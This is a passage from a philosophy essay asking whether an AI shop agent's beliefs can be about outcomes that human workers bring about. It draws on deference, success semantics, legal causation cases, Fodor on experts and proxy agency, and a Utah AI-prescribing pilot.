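The Uzbek sentence might prompt a visit to a translator, but only if the listener already suspected that it was about arthritis. In the artichoke case, the listener understood the rest of the sentence and knew that artichokes were vegetables, which was enough to connect the advice with a shop. So deference seems to work only for someone who understands enough to see what a belief is relevant to. A shop agent usually does, since it knows that kettles are goods and that Dana handles the goods. An agent that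 forwarded a supplier's code that Dana could read but it could not would be more like the person listening to Uzbek.

O'Madagain's own explanation draws on the theory of the extended mind, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, Inga remembers the way to a museum, while Otto has written it in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. Similarly, the grocer's knowledge does for the buyer what the buyer's own ability to recognise artichokes would have done. The buyer can use that knowledge without thinking about words or meanings, just as Inga can use her memory without thinking about how it works.

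The buyer's belief about artichokes can be useful before anyone identifies one, because it sends the buyer to the shop. Many concepts depend on recognition, and someone who could identify a horse only by seeing one can still think about horses when there are none in the room. Asking a grocer takes longer than remembering, and the grocer may be out, but people's own memories can also be slow, as when someone is sure they know what an echidna is but needs a minute to recall it.

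Clark and Chalmers set four conditions for information a person could look up to count as part of that person's mind. Without such conditions, people would already know the contents of their local library. The person must typically use the information, have easy access to it, accept it automatically and have consciously endorsed it in the past. O'Madagain argues that deference comes with typical use and automatic acceptance. He drops conscious endorsement because a child can have the concept of red without ever having endorsed a claim about what it applies to. He also drops easy access because a concept can function before anyone identifies what it refers to. Dropping two of the four conditions is rather generous, but both exceptions are reasonable for concepts.

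### Why anyone would outsource a concept

O'Madagain explains the advantage of deference by comparing two ways Stan and Oliver could memorise a telephone book. If they both start at A, they learn the same entries. If Oliver starts at Z instead, they remember twice as many between them.

Delilah, a doctor, and Harriet, a horticulturalist, want to memorise an encyclopaedia of herbal medicine in which every entry involves a plant and a medical condition. Delilah can identify thousands of conditions but can barely tell an elm from an oak. Harriet knows thousands of plants but thinks that arthritis is a disease of the muscles. O'Madagain assumes that every concept uses about the same amount of memory, and that an entry with two concepts uses twice as much as an entry with one.

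Suppose Delilah and Harriet each have room for 1,000 concepts. If both start at A and master both concepts in each entry, they remember the same 500 entries. If they start at opposite ends, they remember 1,000 different entries between them. Now suppose they still start at opposite ends, but Delilah memorizes only the names of the plants, without learning to identify them, and Harriet does the same with the medical conditions. Each entry then takes up half as much room, so they remember 2,000 entries between them, four times the original 500.

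Delilah and Harriet also each know twice as many entries, unlike Stan and Oliver. Stan does not know the numbers that Oliver has memorised, but Delilah knows that a certain herb relieves arthritis, even if she would need Harriet to find the herb.

The gain is fourfold only if a name learned by rote takes up no memory. If a bare name took up a quarter as much memory as a concept, each of them would remember 800 entries, and the gain would be 3.2-fold. That is still a large advantage, but a shop agent probably relies on Dana because it cannot see the shelf, not to save memory. A language model has learned from text about far more plants and diseases than Delilah or Harriet could memorise.

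O'Madagain thinks real communities divide knowledge this way. Doctors learn from books which medicines suit which conditions, but they often could not pick out the medicines themselves, and they don't need to because the pharmacist can.

### Recognition and expertise

On this account, Dana is like the grocer. The agent knows that the customer wants a kettle and knows whom to ask, and Dana completes the action by finding one. It doesn't matter if Dana reads the message an hour later.

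But the buyer knew almost nothing about artichokes, while the agent may know more about kettles than Dana does. It may be able to explain how a kettle switches itself off, what limescale does to the heating element and how a kettle differs from a samovar. Dana may know none of this and still pick the right box. Dana supplies recognition, the ability to tell on sight that something is a kettle, whereas Ned's doctor supplies expertise, knowledge of what narcolepsy is.

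O'Madagain uses "semantic knowledge" for knowing what a concept refers to, whether by description or by recognition. If a good description is enough, the agent already has this knowledge, and its concept of a kettle is not deferential. The agent is like someone thinking about horses when there are none in the room. In that case, Dana helps the agent act on the concept without supplying its content.

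Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology*, argues that being able to tell things apart is not enough to give a word its reference. Botanists can distinguish fruits from other parts of plants, but English also has a legal term "fruit", for which speakers defer to legal authorities. In American law the term leaves out tomatoes, which botanists count as fruits, and in European Union law it includes carrots, which they don't. On Engelhardt's view, a word's reference depends on whom a community systematically defers to, and this may depend on social power and not on knowledge. If so, the ability to recognise kettles doesn't by itself settle what "kettle" refers to.

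Nobody systematically defers to Dana about kettles. If Dana sincerely thought toasters were kettles and left a toaster at 12 Mill Lane, the agent would still have asked for a kettle. The post office clerk's case is different because people do defer to the post office about which parcels are registered.

Deference may also have to be earned, as Harvey argues in Friend and Ludlow's dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003). He says that a person who defers to Fonzie about what is cool must have compared Fonzie's conception with someone else's, such as Ralph's, and had a reason to prefer it. Calliope replies that a community could have evolved to defer automatically to medical experts, who all happened to have pointed heads. Harvey also distinguishes expertise in a field from authority over the meaning of its words.

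The agent relies on Dana because Dana is at work that day. It has not compared Dana's idea of a kettle with anyone else's, so Harvey would not call this deference. Calliope's example would not help Dana either, because the people with pointed heads in it really are experts.

Other expressions do depend on what Dana knows. Suppose the agent's message ends, "If the customer is out, leave it in the usual place." Dana and the customer agreed months ago on a spot behind the water butt. The agent took the phrase from one of Dana's old delivery notes and knows only that the place is somewhere at number 12. The agent is using an outsourced concept. It understands enough to give a useful instruction but relies on Dana to remember the spot, which no training text could have identified.

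Dana was free to choose any of the six kettles, but the correct place to leave the parcel was already settled before Dana set out. A substitute courier who leaves it in the porch has left it in the wrong place, and Dana could make the same mistake after a long day. What the phrase refers to therefore depends on an arrangement Dana made, not on where Dana or anyone else puts the parcel.

### Who reviews and who dispenses in Utah

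A pilot program in Utah closely resembles the example of the doctor and the pharmacist, with an AI system in the doctor's role. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the state had approved a system from Nolla Health. The system writes initial prescriptions for acne, under three stages of physician review.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of these stages. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly,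 and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month and every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

The physicians judge whether a treatment suits the patient, but they do not dispense it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that prescriptions can go directly to patients or to a local pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share patients' data with licensed Utah pharmacists so they can fill prescriptions. When a pharmacy fills the order, a pharmacist therefore finds the right product.

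Suppose the system prescribes tretinoin, a drug used as a skin cream. The system has never handled a tube of it, but its prescription is useful because a pharmacist can identify one. This fits O'Madagain's account well, but it doesn't imply that any of the people involved determines what "tretinoin" refers to in that prescription.

The reviewing physicians almost certainly do not determine what the word "tretinoin" refers to. In the first stage, two of them read every prescription before anyone fills it, while in the last stage no physician reads most prescriptions, yet the word presumably refers to the same drug in both. A physician who rejects the prescription takes the word to mean tretinoin and thinks that drug is the wrong treatment for the patient's skin. According to ABC News, the pilot can move to its next stage only if the system and the physicians agree in 95 per cent of cases,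 among other conditions. That agreement rate would mean little if each physician's reading determined what the system had prescribed.

The pharmacist is a stronger candidate, with expertise as well as recognition. But when people defer to pharmacists about medicines, they defer to the profession and its standards. If an individual pharmacist took the wrong tube from the drawer, that would be a dispensing error, and the prescription would still be for tretinoin.

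### Chips in London and Chicago

Suppose the agent runs two shops, one in London and one in Chicago, and sends the worker in each the same message: "Please have chips ready for tonight's customers." The London worker fries potatoes, and the Chicago worker opens bags of what Londoners call crisps. If the person who carries out a request determines its content, the agent has asked for two different foods, even though it sent the same message with the same goal.

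This result is less strange than it sounds. On a sign that reads "No parking here", "here" refers to wherever the sign hangs. Engelhardt's fruit example shows that one spelling can belong to two terms when people defer to different authorities. "Chips" could likewise be a British word in the London shop and an American one in Chicago. The agent might even be relying on this, if it wants each shop to serve whatever local people call chips.

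A problem arises when the recipient is not typical of the place. Suppose a Londoner who joined the Chicago shop yesterday reads the message and fries some potatoes. The other staff would say that the newcomer had misunderstood, and the newcomer would probably agree. But if the newcomer's interpretation determined what the request meant, then the newcomer carried it out perfectly, and nobody who acts on a message in good faith could ever misunderstand it.

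Saying that the agent's goal has failed only raises the same question about the goal. If the newcomer's interpretation also determines what the agent wanted, the agent wanted fried potatoes and got them. We can count the evening as a failure only if some of the goal's content does not come from the person who acted on the message.

O'Madagain is not committed to the extreme view. His buyer defers to the neighbour who recommended artichokes, and the grocer comes in only later. If the grocer had pointed to Jerusalem artichokes, which are the tubers of a kind of sunflower, the buyer would have gone home with the wrong vegetable, because the neighbour meant something else. At other points O'Madagain treats the grocer as the expert whose knowledge underlies the buyer's belief, so he doesn't fully settle whose mind fixes its content. The example makes most sense if the neighbour's word, with the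 usage behind it, determines what the belief is about, and the grocer helps the buyer act on it.

On this reading, the account allows that a recipient can misunderstand. The grocer who points to the sunflower tubers is wrong, and so is the newcomer in Chicago. But the account no longer supports the claim that reference depends on whoever carries out the request. The grocer seems more like an expert as the philosopher Jerry Fodor understood experts, an instrument that a thinker uses. Dana can fix the reference of "the usual place" by having made the arrangement, but not merely by delivering the parcel.

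Whether the London worker also misunderstood depends on facts about the agent. If it had ordered forty bags of crisps for each shop that morning, its message was probably about those bags, and the London worker fried potatoes by mistake. If it had ordered nothing and would have accepted either food, neither worker got the message wrong. Each made a choice the agent had left to them, as Dana did with the six kettles.

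## The case that a human decision breaks the chain

Dana doesn't have to act on the agent's message, and could leave the kettle until Monday or delete the message and go home. According to the third position, this freedom separates the agent from whatever happens next, so the agent sent a message but Dana made the delivery.

The idea comes from law and the philosophy of action. Courts often have to decide whether someone caused a harm that another person's decision also helped cause, and philosophers have puzzled over intended results that come about through somebody else. Neither discussion is about reference, but if beliefs get their content from success in action, what an agent's beliefs are about may depend on whose success it was.

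### Free acts in the law

Almost every event depends on countless earlier ones. If a diner stabs somebody with a table knife, the stabbing depends on the waiter having laid the table, but nobody would say that the waiter caused it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people usually stop tracing the consequences of an action at a voluntary act or a coincidence (summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*).

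If someone lights a forest fire and a breeze spreads it, the damage is still a consequence of lighting the fire. But if a second person pours petrol on the flames, and the forest would not have burned otherwise, the damage is not a consequence of what the first person did, even if the first person wanted the whole forest to burn. The second person's act breaks the chain only if it is fully voluntary, which it is not if they acted in ignorance, under duress or without a fair choice.

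Lawyers call this an intervening act, and English courts ask whether it was free, deliberate and informed. The leading case is *R v Kennedy*. According to the case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who wanted something to help him sleep. The man injected himself and then seemed to stop breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but in 2007 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the conviction. It considered when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug and dies, and answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

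The judges relied partly on a passage by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, which the Court of Appeal quotes in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). Williams wrote that urging someone to do something, or telling them that they will benefit or that it is their duty, may make them much more likely to do it. But it does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, because their decision starts a new chain of causation.

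The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish developed the same thought in a 1985 essay on complicity. On Kadish's account, the doctrine of intervening causes reflects a belief that people could have chosen otherwise, however strongly they were influenced. We therefore do not regard a voluntary act as the effect of earlier events, as we do a fire or a flood. So the law needs a separate doctrine, complicity, to hold people liable for crimes they encourage others to commit.

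Some deliberate acts do not break the chain. LawTeacher's *R v Pagett* (2021) describes how Pagett shot at a police officer who was trying to arrest him, then used a pregnant teenage girl as a human shield. The officer returned fire and killed her. A jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter, and his appeal failed. The court in *Pagett, Regina v* (1983) asked whether the second act was "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should regard it alone as the cause. The officer meant to shoot, but he was responding to a danger that Pagett had created, whereas nobody had put the man in Kennedy's case under that kind of pressure.

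A recent murder case depended on what counts as an informed decision. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in 2015 after taking a sedative and drinking whisky that Benjamin Field had given him. Farquhar believed that Field loved him, but Field secretly wanted him to die. A jury convicted Field of murder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know Field's intention. In April 2026, different judges of the same court disagreed, reasoning that Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and that Field's secret purpose did not change what Farquhar was doing. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court has unanimously rejected the prosecution's appeal and confirmed that *Kennedy* is still good law.

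By this standard, Dana is well informed. Dana knows what is in the parcel and where it is going, and does not need to know that the agent is trying to get a good review.

### Results that come about through someone else

Philosophers call a related problem causal deviance. It arises when someone gets the result they intended, but by a route so different from the one they planned that the result hardly seems to be their achievement.

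Bernstein (2018), in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, gives an example called Bad Shot. An assassin shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes a second assassin, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same person, and the second assassin shoots the victim dead. If the first assassin had not fired, the victim would have lived. The first assassin fired to bring about the victim's death by gunshot, and firing did bring it about. Yet Bernstein thinks the missed shot should count only as an attempt.

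A second agent can also come between an intention and a person's own body. According to the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action if a suitable mental state, such as an intention, causes it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed because of cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

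Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* discusses a version that the philosopher John Bishop called heteromesial, or second-agent, deviance, where the path from an intention to the matching behaviour runs through another agent's intentional action. In Christopher Peacocke's well-known example, a neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions from their brain state and decides to produce exactly the nerve signals needed to carry them out. The person's arm goes up just as they intended. But Bishop points out that how the body moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist always chooses to match the person's intentions.

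Dana is in a somewhat similar position. Even if Dana has carried out every request the agent ever sent, Dana still decides whether this kettle leaves the shop.

According to Buckareff, Myles Brand thought that any causal chain running through a second agent's action undermines the first agent's agency, while Bishop thought that some such chains are harmless. Buckareff's own argument concerns cases in which the second agent intervenes directly and can guarantee the outcome.

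### An argument about what the agent believes

Combining these ideas with success semantics gives an argument that the agent's beliefs do not extend as far as Mill Lane:

1. A belief gets its content from the conditions under which the agent's own actions fulfil its desires.
2. If another person freely and knowingly decides to bring about an outcome, the outcome is that person's achievement and not the result of the first agent's action.
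3. Dana freely and knowingly decides to take the kettle to 12 Mill Lane.
4. So the kettle's arrival is not a success of the agent's action, and it cannot help to give the agent's beliefs their content.

The conclusion concerns beliefs and goals, so the words in the message could still have their inherited reference.

If the argument works, whatever counts as the agent's success must happen before the kettle reaches the doorstep. Sending the message is one candidate, but the software would send it just as well if the customer lived in Peru, so this kind of success could not connect the agent's belief with where the customer lives.

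A defender of the argument could not easily extend the agent's success to Dana's compliance and stop there, even though compliance is what the agent asked for. Dana complies by freely deciding to take the kettle, and that decision was supposed to cut the agent off from the result. If the decision can be part of the agent's success, there is no obvious reason to leave out the bicycle ride. Counting compliance as success would also leave the original problem unsolved, because Dana can comply perfectly by going to number 12 even if the customer moved away last week.

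Dana's decision is fairly clearly free. Dana needs the wages, but ordinary economic pressure falls far short of the threats that amount to duress. The clerk's case is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, an intervening act breaks the chain in English and American law only if, among other conditions, the person did not act under the compulsion of a legal duty. If post office rules with the force of law oblige the clerk to register any parcel that meets the requirements, the clerk's entry would not break the chain, although Dana's journey might.

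The argument also applies to humans who act through other people. A manager who runs a warehouse by telephone gets everything done through other people's free decisions. If those decisions cut the manager off from the results, the manager's beliefs about the stock would be no more connected to the shelves than the agent's beliefs are to Mill Lane.

One possible answer is that, in success semantics, all the actions a belief could prompt count, including ones never taken, such as the manager walking into the warehouse and picking up a box. The shop agent cannot walk anywhere, but it can do some things without a human intermediary. For instance, it can use mapping software to work out the distance to 12 Mill Lane and set the delivery charge. If it wants to charge the customer the correct amount, it will succeed only if its information about where the customer lives is right. The belief would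 then have some connection with the house even if nothing Dana does counts.

### Inducing someone to act

Hart and Honoré would probably not accept the premise about free decisions in the form the argument needs. Their statement of the rule, which the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, is about a second person who "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and is not acting in concert with the first. Dana is acting on the agent's request and is not exploiting anything.

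They also describe inducement as a separate relation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, even a fully voluntary act may leave the chain intact if the first person gave the second a reason to act, for example by bribing, advising or persuading them. We then say that the first person procured or induced the act. They make another exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit, so someone who leaves a car unlocked where thieves are common may share responsibility for the theft.

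The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list supports the same conclusion. A second person breaks the chain only if they act independently of any motive the first person supplied and are seriously at fault, which usually means intending the harm. Dana meets neither condition, because the message gave Dana a reason to go to Mill Lane and there is nothing wrong with delivering a kettle.

Williams and Kadish take a harder line, because on their view encouragement does not cause a voluntary act at all. The disagreement about causation is real, but someone who hires a killer is guilty under either approach. Kadish bases this guilt on complicity, a relation between the person who encourages a crime and the crime itself. A theory of content could use a similar relation. It would need to explain how the agent's request is connected with the delivery, but it would not have to call the connection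 "causation".

Courts do not apply the rule automatically either. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. More than a year later, Belgian doctors lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge, reasoning that the man's decision and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. When the court quashed Field's conviction in 2026, it named *Wallace* among the difficult decisions that made it desirable for the Supreme Court to look at *Kennedy* again.

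### Responsibility and dependence

Courts use the law of causation to decide whom to punish and who should pay compensation, a purpose that success semantics does not share. They usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which lawyers call causation in fact. They then ask whether the connection between the act and the harm was close enough for liability. The rule about intervening acts is part of this second question.

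In *Kennedy*, the man would not have died that night from that syringe if Kennedy had not prepared it. The House of Lords could quash Kennedy's conviction without denying this. Likewise, the kettle would not have reached Mill Lane without the agent's message, whoever deserves the credit for taking it there. Success semantics is about how the fulfilment of a desire depends on an action and on the way things are, and rules for distributing blame were not designed to determine that.

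Applying those rules to content would also have a strange result. Suppose the agent asks Dana to deliver a sealed box without saying that it contains a kettle. Dana makes a free and informed decision to deliver a box, but not to deliver a kettle. In Field's case, the Court of Appeal accepted that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar's decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because he would not have known how dangerous the whisky was. By similar reasoning, the arrival of the box would be Dana's doing, but the arrival of the kettle would be the agent's. The less the agent told Dana, the more of the result would count as the agent's own success. That may make sense as a rule about blame for a hidden danger, but it would be an odd way to decide what an agent has beliefs about.

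Even when the question is who is responsible, another person's free decision may not break the chain. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* describes a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent robber, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting an 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely does so. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 0.8 chance of success.

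Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally blameworthy for the killing in both versions. Whether he speaks or pulls a trigger, Stringer directly does something that leads to Mouzone's death in the way he intended and foresaw. Omar is also fully to blame, which a gun could not be, but this does not reduce Stringer's blame. Blomberg accepts that Stringer would escape legal liability when he merely tells Omar the truth, and that it may be wrong to say Stringer killed Mouzone in that case.

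This last concession helps with the kettle case. It may be wrong to say that the agent delivered the kettle, because "deliver" could describe only what Dana did. But the agent's desire was for the customer to have the kettle. Even if only Dana delivered it, that desire could still have been fulfilled, and the agent's action could still have helped fulfil it. Blomberg's argument also does not depend on Omar having authority to act for Stringer, so it is separate from the view that one person's act can count as another's.

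### How people judge an instigator

Experiments can show whether ordinary judgements about causation follow the legal rule. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) tested this with a story based loosely on a real criminal case. Adam contacts Ben online, meets him and gives him detailed instructions for attacking Veronica. Ben attacks her at home, and she dies of her injuries. Ben says he would not have done it without the instructions, while Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause.

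In the first study, 90 people in the UK rated how causally responsible, blameworthy and deserving of punishment each man was. They did this twice, once rating each man separately from 0 to 100 and once dividing 100 points between them. When the researchers combined the two sets of answers, Ben received 58.4 per cent of the causal responsibility and Adam 41.6 per cent.

Some of the 99 participants in the second study read a version in which Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. A third study, with 136 participants, varied what each man wanted. Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben killed her either intentionally or by accident. The table gives the average causal responsibility ratings when Veronica died directly from the attack and participants could choose any number from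 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | Adam, who gave the instructions | Ben, who carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Second study | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| Third study, Adam wanted her dead | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Third study, Adam wanted her hurt but not killed | 80.3 | 95.4 |

In most versions, people rated Ben as more of a cause than Adam, but they never came close to treating Ben's decision as ending Adam's involvement. When Adam wanted Veronica dead, the difference between the two men was not statistically significant. Whether Ben meant to kill her did not change how people compared them. When she died later from the fall, people rated both men as somewhat less responsible, though the effect was only just significant and the average ratings stayed above 75.

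These results count against the idea that people ordinarily think a free decision breaks the connection with an earlier request. They are less of a problem for Hart and Honoré, who would say that Adam induced Ben to act. Cheung and colleagues observe that earlier experiments mostly used cases in which the second person acted independently, like the stranger with the petrol, or acted unknowingly or under constraint.

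The ratings probably also reflect blame. Adam's score was higher when he wanted the death, which resembles the old legal maxim that no intended harm is too remote. An order to kill makes a death more likely than an order to hurt someone, so part of the difference could reflect a judgement about causation alone. But every story was about a violent death, and people were rating "causal responsibility" for it, a phrase that suggests guilt. They might judge the delivery of a kettle differently, and might not regard an AI agent as they regard Adam. The studies are better evidence about how people connect an instigator with a crime than about what determines the content of a belief.

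### Why Dana is unlike the second assassin

Simple dependence between an action and its outcome is not quite enough for success semantics, as Bad Shot shows. The first assassin's shot was necessary for the victim's death, which fulfilled the assassin's desire. But the assassin fired because he or she falsely believed that the gun was pointing at the victim. If any outcome that depends on an action counted equally as its success, that belief might instead be about whether a colleague was asleep nearby.

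A similar accident could happen in the shop. Suppose Dana's phone buzzes when the agent's message arrives. Dana doesn't read the message, but the buzz reminds Dana of a promise to lend the customer a kettle, and Dana takes one round after work. The customer would not have a kettle without the message, but this should not count as an ordinary success for the agent's beliefs about the order.

In the normal case, Dana acts because of the message's content. If the agent had asked for a toaster, Dana would have packed a toaster, and if it had written "14 Mill Lane", Dana would have gone next door. The second assassin responded only to a noise, so a car backfiring would have had the same effect, and nothing about the first assassin's plan influenced whom the second one shot. The relevant connection therefore requires the outcome to vary with the content of the request, by roughly the route the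 agent expected. The route does not have to match in every detail. Bernstein notes that even the best planner does not know the exact second an intended event will happen, and the agent does not need to know whether Dana will turn left or right at the church.

This reply does not deal with Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who also responds to content. If the person had intended to raise the other arm, the neurophysiologist would have raised that one. But the neurophysiologist acts between a person's intention and the movement of that person's own arm, so the person never acts. Dana acts only after the agent has composed and sent a message, and sending it was the agent's own action, whatever happens to the kettle.

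The arrangement would be closer to Peacocke's example if the shop's owner read the agent's plans and, when they seemed sensible, wrote and sent the messages personally. The owner's decision would then come between the agent's goal and the first thing the agent was supposed to do, and it would be reasonable to ask whether the agent had acted at all. Even so, Bishop's view allows for harmless cases of this kind, and such cases would not show that every later decision by a courier cuts the agent off from its results.

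Buckareff also argues that the second agent does not have to be a person, which weakens the appeal to human freedom. If a surgeon implanted a device that carried out someone's intentions whenever they matched the surgeon's own, the device would undermine that person's agency in the same way, because it would be implementing the surgeon's intentions. Agency in these examples depends on who controls the movement, not on whether the intermediary has free will.

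### When Dana's knowledge explains the success

A more limited version of the third position survives these replies. On this version, a free decision does not automatically separate the agent from the outcome, but the delivery may succeed because of what Dana knows rather than what the agent believes.

Suppose the house number's digits are reversed in the agent's file, so the agent asks Dana to take the kettle to 21 Mill Lane. Dana has delivered to this customer before and goes to number 12. The agent gets what it wanted. Dana acted because of the agent's message and took the kettle to the customer the agent meant, so this differs from the case of the second assassin waking up. But the agent's belief about the address was false, and the kettle reached the right house because Dana's belief was true.

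The same can be true when the agent has the address right. If Dana knows where the customer lives and never looks at the number, the kettle will reach number 12 whatever the file contains. The delivery still depends on the message, since Dana would have stayed in the shop without it, but not on the agent's belief about the address. If Dana would succeed regardless of that belief, this delivery gives no reason to say that the belief is about number 12 rather than number 21.

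Other actions might provide a reason. If the agent has an invoice posted to 21 Mill Lane, a postal worker who has never met the customer will probably put it through the wrong door. A belief that doesn't affect Dana's deliveries can still affect whether the post arrives, and Whyte's principle counts both kinds of action. The problem would become serious only if the people the agent relied on corrected the same kind of mistake nearly every time. Its seriousness for a particular belief depends on how much more often the agent's actions succeed when that belief is true than when it is false.

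The agent's other beliefs may still help explain the delivery. It believed that the customer had ordered a kettle, and if that had been false, Dana would have arrived with something the customer did not want. It may also have believed that Dana knew where the customer lived. When Dana ignores the number and goes to the right house anyway, sending the message works partly because that belief is true.

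None of this depends on Dana being free. A delivery robot with its own customer records could correct 21 to 12 as Dana did, and the correct address in its records would explain the success equally well. A courier who is completely free to refuse but always delivers to the address given would leave the kettle at number 21, and the agent's mistake would explain why the customer never received it.

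## The case that people are part of the agent's means

If a delivery robot could stand between the agent and Mill Lane without cutting the agent off from what happens there, perhaps Dana can too. According to the fourth position, Dana is part of the agent's means, like a van, so the agent's beliefs and goals can be about a doorstep that only Dana will see. Three independent arguments support this view: one from how people use experts, one from how people act through representatives, and one from how signals get their meaning.

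### Consulting an expert

Like Putnam, Jerry Fodor could not tell an elm from a beech. In *The Elm and the Expert*, a 1994 book of lectures, he agreed with Putnam that he could still think about elms, but disagreed about the role experts play in this.

Fodor thought that content is information. Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that this means content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between the world and words or brain states. Roughly, a thought is about elms if it has the right kind of dependable connection with elms.

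Lee (1995), in *Review of Jerry Fodor (1994), "The Elm and the Expert"*, describes how experts fit into this picture. People can think about what would make their own thoughts true and what would cause them. They can therefore design experiments, which are situations in which they will come to believe something if and only if it is true. A chemist who wants to know whether a liquid is acidic dips litmus paper into it. Someone who wants to know whether a tree is an elm can ask a botanist, and a reliable botanist will say yes if and only if it is one.

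Litmus paper helps us detect acid, but nobody thinks it determines what "acid" means. According to Lee, Fodor thought reliance on experts was likewise only a way of finding things out, and that Putnam was wrong to treat it as part of what gives "elm" its meaning. Cappelen and Deutsch also separate finding out from meaning, but they think Putnam did too.

Fodor rejects deference but keeps the causal chain, in which the tree affects what the botanist sees, then what the botanist says, and then what the listener believes. *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* (Horsey, 2006) is a development of Fodor's theory. Horsey holds that having a concept requires an internal state that reliably correlates with the presence of the thing. The correlation can depend on more than perception. A birdwatcher may need a book to identify a robin, and someone who knows only that echidnas are Australian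 animals can be connected with echidnas through experts.

Horsey calls this last connection deference, which shows that the line is less sharp than Fodor suggested. If a concept gets its content from a dependable connection that runs through a botanist, the botanist contributes to that content. But a field guide or a genetic test could make the same contribution. If the botanist mistakenly identifies a beech as an elm, the listener has a false belief about elms, just as a bad strip of litmus paper gives a false result about acidity.

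The same reasoning can apply to people who act. An experimenter arranges for a belief to depend on a fact. Someone who makes a request instead arranges for a fact to depend on a message, so the kettle goes to whichever house the agent names. Dana's ability to read, ride a bicycle and recognise a kettle makes the outcome depend reliably on the message, just as the botanist's training makes the listener's belief depend reliably on the facts. Dana does not have to fix the meaning of "kettle" any more than the botanist has to fix the meaning of "elm".

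This extension goes beyond Fodor's theory, in which information passes from the world to the thinker. In a delivery, the causation runs from the thinker to the world, and causing something is not the same as carrying information about it. To get content from the delivery, one has to add success semantics.

Fodor thought that knowledge and success go together. Brook and Stainton quote his claim that creatures with beliefs and desires have mechanisms to ensure they "generally know the facts upon which the success of their behaviour depends". Fodor compared these mechanisms to the police, whose work against counterfeiters ensures that most things that look like dollar bills are genuine. Brook and Stainton object that he shows only that failures are rare, and never identifies anything that does the job of the police. In a shop, such mechanisms are easier to identify, because the company has an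 order form with customers' addresses for the agent to use, and staff who can tell the agent when something has gone wrong.

The comparison with experiments works less well for official acts, such as registering a parcel at the post office, where the clerk's entry is what makes the parcel registered. These acts need a different account.

### Acting through a representative

In proxy agency, what one person does counts as another person's doing it. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, describes a homeowner who gives someone a power of attorney to sign the papers for a sale. When that person signs, the homeowner sells the house. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* uses the example of Barack Obama's denial in 2017 that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. His spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, gave the statement to the press, but Obama counts as having made the denial.

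Lewis could have refused to deliver the statement. But when he delivered it, Obama made the denial through Lewis's free act.

This works only if the principal, the person represented, authorises the proxy and the proxy keeps to what the principal authorised. The audience also has to understand how spokespeople work and know that this person is one. If Lewis had made the same remark to a friend who didn't know his job, Obama would not have denied anything.

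Ludwig explains the conditions using Searle's idea of status functions, which depend on collective acceptance. Being a spokesperson and being an official statement are both status functions. A person in an official role can also give a status to other things. For instance, a notary who stamps an agreement makes it officially recognised in later dealings.

A principal contributes to the result in two ways. Ludwig holds that people are agents of any event their actions cause, so the homeowner is an agent of the sale simply by having helped cause it. Granting the power of attorney is also part of what makes the signature a sale by the homeowner. Ludwig compares this to chess, where the players' moves make up the game as well as causing it to happen.

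Getting the kettle to the doorstep takes only the causal kind of agency. It would still be there if Dana turned out to be an impostor who had never worked at the shop. "Deliver" may still describe only what Dana does, like the verbs that Ludwig says require a person to act without anyone else's agency in between. If somebody else butters your bread at your request, you have not buttered it, but you are still an agent of its getting buttered.

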